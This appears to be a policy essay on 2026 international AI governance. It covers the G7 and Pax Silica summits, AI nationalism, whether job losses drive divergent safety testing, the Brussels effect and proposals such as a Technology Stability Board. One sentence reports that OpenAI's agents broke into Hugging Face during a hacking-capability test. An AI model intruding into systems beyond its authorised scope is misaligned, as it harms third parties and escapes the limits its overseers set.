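On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders met the heads of several AI companies at the group's summit in Évian, France. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, said afterwards that there was a consensus on finding a way to "align standards between the democracies", according to Hemmadi (2026) in the Canadian business publication The Logic. Such an arrangement would exclude China.

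A week later Washington hosted a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and other things that AI needs. The EU joined, and the alliance was expected to reach 24 members that week. Tao (2026) adds that the founding declaration is not legally binding and that France saw the alliance as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao's article, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and draws on Western press reports. The Washington think tank Brookings titled its July briefing on the season's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

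China has been gathering partners too. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) describes the two powers as building rival AI blocs while the EU, which lacks the chips, infrastructure or models to compete with them on equal terms, tries to depend less on both.

By November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, which it planned for members to endorse in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries complained that its definitions were vague, disagreed with Washington over the term "superintelligence" and saw risks to their freedom to regulate (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, Euronews, 2026).

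The worry about freedom to regulate matters most for safety testing. A government that has promised to coordinate its economic security with Washington may hesitate to take an American model off the market. But members of a security bloc that agree on which suppliers to trust may also find it easier to rely on each other's testing laboratories. Their safety tests could therefore become more alike while diverging from China's. Both effects would occur even with full employment.

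### Industrial policy and different ideas about regulation

Governments also favour their own AI companies for commercial reasons. Aaronson, who calls such policies "AI nationalism", writes that officials distort trade because business leaders press them to limit foreign competitors, because they want leverage over other governments, because they believe that only domestic suppliers can guarantee local control or protect data, or because they want to hold back a rival for national security. She does not list protecting workers as a reason, although she mentions harm to jobs among the effects of AI that governments hope to limit.

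Job losses have caused this kind of policy before. Aaronson calls the most harmful versions "beggar thy neighbour", a term that goes back to the economist Joan Robinson. She used it for governments that tried to raise employment in the 1930s with tariffs and cheaper currencies, at other countries' expense.

Aaronson finds that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies. Those that have are mostly rich and already strong in AI, such as the United States, China and the EU. If anger at foreign automation were the main cause, countries that import nearly all their AI should be among the first to act. But these importers have less to gain from a barrier because they have no domestic supplier to switch to.

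Concern about jobs can even make a government want more AI. When Canada launched its national AI strategy in June, the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to use AI to create jobs and warned that slow adoption could drive talent abroad and leave critical parts of the country's AI industry under foreign control.

Governments that share the same principles can still write different rules because they disagree about what regulation is for. In about 2024 Fritz and Giardini of the Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital laws, compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. They classified 70 requirements by the OECD principles that 47 governments had endorsed, such as fairness and accountability. More than 30 per cent of China's requirements concerned fairness, compared with 15 per cent of the EU's. More than 40 per cent of the EU's requirements concerned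 accountability.

China and the EU both forbid discrimination, but China requires companies that recommend products to avoid price discrimination, while the EU requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in their training data. A European audit of training data would be of little help to Chinese officials checking whether an online shop charges some customers more. These rules were written before AI had visibly displaced workers, so they provide a baseline for judging whether job losses make divergence worse.

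The most direct recent obstacle to shared testing also had a cause other than protectionism. In autumn 2026 France proposed that the G7 coordinate safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about risks and incidents through a new working group. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked the plan. The refusal fits the administration's general opposition to regulating AI. In September it rejected any push to regulate the technology, while 20 countries, including Canada, called at the United Nations for stronger oversight (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Protecting workers would have been an odd reason to refuse, because the French plan would not have let any product into the United States.

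### What would show that job losses add to these causes

Each motive should leave a different pattern in the rules.

| Motive | Whose AI the rule restricts | Where it applies first | Treatment of domestic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Rival states' | Government devices, networks, defence | Free to sell at home, sometimes barred from export |
| Industrial policy | Any foreign company's | Sectors with a domestic developer | Favoured |
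| Regulatory tradition | Everyone's | Wherever lawmakers see harm | Same rules |
| Job protection | Everyone's, or all foreign companies' if voters blame foreigners | Occupations that are losing work | Restricted too, unless developers win an exemption |

Suppose Germany began to require a German certificate for American translation software soon after many translators lost work. Security would be an unlikely motive, since the United States is an ally. Germany could more plausibly be trying to help DeepL, a German translation company. A similar rule in a field with no German supplier would be stronger evidence that Germany was protecting jobs, especially if the rule also restricted European software.

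Comparing countries would probably not settle the question, because there are too few of them. Suppose five of ten countries with heavy job losses adopt domestic-only testing, and three of ten with light losses do. Even if job losses made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in three.

Votes within a legislature would be better evidence. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall used them in *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks* (2015) to study Chinese import competition in the United States between 1990 and 2010. House members whose districts faced more of this competition voted in a more protectionist way on trade bills, but no differently on other bills. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing votes on a rule that would refuse foreign test results with the share of local jobs that AI has displaced, but Congress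 does not seem to have voted on such a rule yet.

The result on trade bills supports the third link in the chain, from voters to law, but gives less support to the fourth. Legislators' votes on AI testing may follow local job losses if they treat it as a trade question. If they treat it as a technical or security question, Feigenbaum and Hall's finding on other bills suggests that job losses would make little difference.

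### How different rules can improve safety

A second regulator is useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, as when the United States refused to approve thalidomide. But regulators that use the same methods can miss the same things. If two laboratories each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they use the same questions and settings, a fault that one misses will probably be missed by the other too, and both will miss nearly one in ten. If their mistakes coincide on half of all faults and are unrelated on the rest, both will miss about 5.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01).

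This is a reason for AI institutes not to standardise everything. They could agree on how to record the model version, token limit and scoring, so that each can understand the others' results. They could still write some of their own questions, as France did before it shared its cybersecurity questions with Britain.

More regulators also raise more false alarms. If each of ten regulators wrongly blocks a safe model 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, at least one will block it about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Each mistake affects only one country, though, and regulators that share evidence can correct it.

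### Learning from other countries' laws

Governments do not know which AI rules work, so they could learn faster by trying several at once than by adopting one. New York City, for example, requires bias audits for hiring tools. In 2024 researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall under it, which makes it hard to tell whether the others were breaking the law. A country drafting a similar law can learn from this and define more clearly which tools the law covers. If every country had already copied New York's wording, they would all have the same loophole.

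Fritz and Giardini also think governments should learn from each other. They point to Brazil's precise list of information that companies must disclose and South Korea's detailed procedure for requesting it. But governments can learn little from each other's rules unless someone can compare the results. Countries differ on which incidents companies must report, to whom and how soon. If one country records 40 chatbot incidents and its neighbour records 400, the neighbour may have worse chatbots or a stricter duty to report.

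Protectionist rules make poor experiments because their effects are hard to isolate. If a government bans foreign chatbots but exempts domestic ones, any change in the number of incidents could come from the ban, from differences between the products, or from people secretly using foreign chatbots.

### When one strict rule spreads

Companies sometimes follow the strictest rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" because the EU often sets the strictest rule. The effect requires a market too big to abandon, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a product that would be expensive to vary by country.

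The EU required phones to charge through a USB-C port, and in 2023 Apple put one on its new iPhones worldwide. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, the company did so in Europe but kept the old arrangement in most other countries. Changing hardware for one region costs much more than changing a software setting.

AI rules include both kinds. Training a large model is so expensive that a developer will usually do it only once, so a European rule on training data or on protecting the model from theft could affect users everywhere. A duty to test the model could too, because developers will still know the results when they release it elsewhere. Rules about how a chatbot behaves are easier to confine to one country, because a company can give the chatbot different instructions and filters in each.

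There is some evidence that the AI Act has influence abroad. Nearly half of the companies that cite it in their public statements on governance have no legal duty to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). But companies can cite the Act without following it, and some of these may be preparing to sell in Europe. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, so the statements cannot yet show whether companies will pay to meet them voluntarily.

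Companies can also keep a product out of a market instead of changing it. Fritz and Giardini mention Meta delaying its AI tools in the EU, Apple holding back its AI features there and OpenAI leaving China in 2024. Meta and Apple did launch theirs in the EU in spring 2025, Meta with fewer features. If trade pressure such as the threatened Section 301 investigation leads the EU to soften the Act, there will be less of it to spread to other countries.

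Rules that protect jobs would probably not spread this way. A company that must keep human agents in its Lyon call centre still has reason to use cheaper software elsewhere. A requirement to test in a domestic laboratory cannot spread either, because other countries do not ask for that laboratory's certificate. The Brussels effect could therefore reduce divergence caused by strict safety laws while doing little about any divergence caused by job losses.

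### Small companies and lenient countries

Fritz and Giardini expect divergence to hurt small companies most, as in the hiring-software example, and to leave worldwide sales to the largest. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson says fragmentation is already costly for Canadian companies and advises the government to make existing rulebooks work together rather than add another. One way to do this is a "crosswalk", a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. Singapore and the United States have made one for their voluntary AI frameworks, so a company can reuse work done for one to meet the other.

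Different rules can also slow the response to an accident. A company whose chatbot causes harm in several countries may have to notify regulators in each of them, sometimes more than one per country, while its staff are needed to fix the fault. Small companies have fewer staff to do both.

The opposite danger is that developers move to the country with the weakest rules. Moving does little to avoid rules on products, because the EU AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever their offices are. Regulators can also loosen their rules to keep companies from leaving. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed law on liability for AI and defended the withdrawal in October against members of the European Parliament who wanted to revive the law (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Commission may have been responding to competition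 from lenient countries, or it may have thought the law unnecessary or impossible to pass.

Weak rules for research and testing are harder to deal with, because a model can do harm abroad before anyone sells it there. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. A European sales rule would not have prevented that. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

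A government could attract developers by promising not to ask about their experiments. Aaronson describes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as trying to buy their way into the top group of AI producers, and Saudi Arabia announced a $40 billion investment in 2024. But their main attraction is money, and there seems to be no good evidence that a leading developer has moved its most dangerous research to escape safety rules. Job losses could make such promises more likely, because a government facing high unemployment may want a new data centre badly enough to ask few questions about what runs in it.

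### Whether fear for jobs could lead to common rules

Labour movements have often wanted international rules. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, rests partly on the argument that a country with poor working conditions makes it harder for others to improve theirs. The same argument applies to automation. If Canada alone required human agents in call centres, its companies would pay more than American competitors that used software. Canadian unions and employers would then both have a reason to want the same rule in the United States.

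A common rule about when employers may replace people would not require anyone to share a safety evaluation. The public may not want such a rule to be international, either. Lundgren and Tallberg found weaker support for international rules on AI at work than on AI in war.

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are the main evidence for a more direct route. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. According to the same report, the EU has renewed its push for a global pact in the hope that Trump's weaker position and voters' anger will make agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opening to talk to Congress about common rules for the world, but expected the work to take time.

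Other accounts give AI a smaller role in the election result. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, though they think the result could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. Brando Benifei, who chairs the European Parliament's delegation for relations with Washington, pointed to the cost of living, civil rights and immigration enforcement (The Brussels Times' *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election ‘rebuke to Trump’* (2026)). AI could still have moved some votes without being a main campaign issue.

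Concern about AI and data centres also goes well beyond jobs. Echikson and Bologa report that many Democrats campaigned against data centres that use too much energy, and that voters in ten states approved moves to halt new construction. People who vote for such a halt may be worried about their electricity bills. The surveys would need to separate concerns about bills, jobs and safety before anyone could attribute the EU's new opening to displaced workers.

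The opportunity may be limited in any case. Trump can veto bills and still controls trade and foreign policy. Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, warned that a president constrained at home could become more active abroad. The EU was also seeking agreement before Americans voted. In October, Jozef Síkela, its commissioner for international partnerships, told the European Parliament that the EU wanted to work with others on model evaluation, verification and peer review. Members broadly supported cooperation, including with China, but disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI at home.

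### The proposals of late 2026

Three other proposals for common action were under discussion by early December.

| Proposal | Who backs it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Stability Board | Canada, with support from civil-society groups in Europe | A permanent international body for AI safety |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
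| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | António Guterres | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight |

The Paris Call comes closest to shared testing, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Most of the companies with the strongest models could exchange alerts under it, but the two governments with the most power over AI developers have made no commitments under it. Guterres' proposal, reported in Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), could include both governments only if they agree.

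The Technology Stability Board is named after and modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members, but it brings together their finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which review how well each member has carried out agreed reforms. It also publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. An AI version could list the models that need the most testing and let members examine one another's methods.

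The United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board, but China is outside the AI institutes' network and Pax Silica. An AI board with the Financial Stability Board's membership could bring together both sides of the main political divide. It would still leave out most countries, and members could ignore advice they disliked.

Carney's interest in the idea grew out of concerns about security and financial risk. Before the G7 summit in June, he compared the withdrawal of Anthropic's models to the 2008 crisis (The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). At the lunch in Évian, according to an OpenAI executive quoted by Hemmadi, the company's head, Sam Altman, suggested a forum where countries could set standards together, and Carney likened it to the Financial Stability Board. The board's chairman, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 in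 August that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

By September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija (2026), *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to proposed chatbot rules at home and $150 million for AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press (2026), *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). On 3 December, he said the global tech stability board had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija (2026), *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). He and Carney were still promoting the idea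 abroad (Global News (2026), *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*).

The reasons reported for the three proposals do not include job losses. The "risks" Guterres wants to manage could include unemployment, but neither of the Paris Call's two main promises concerns work. The subjects Gomez listed at the G7 lunch were economic gains, child safety and cyber threats. Canada's government discusses jobs in its industrial strategy, but cites cyberattacks when it asks for a global board.

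Keeping employment and safety separate may make agreement easier. The United States and the Philippines have opposite interests in where call-centre work goes, but neither wants a chatbot to help someone attack a hospital. If displaced workers persuaded ministers to put employment on the board's agenda, its members would have to negotiate over whose jobs to protect before they could agree on how to test a model.
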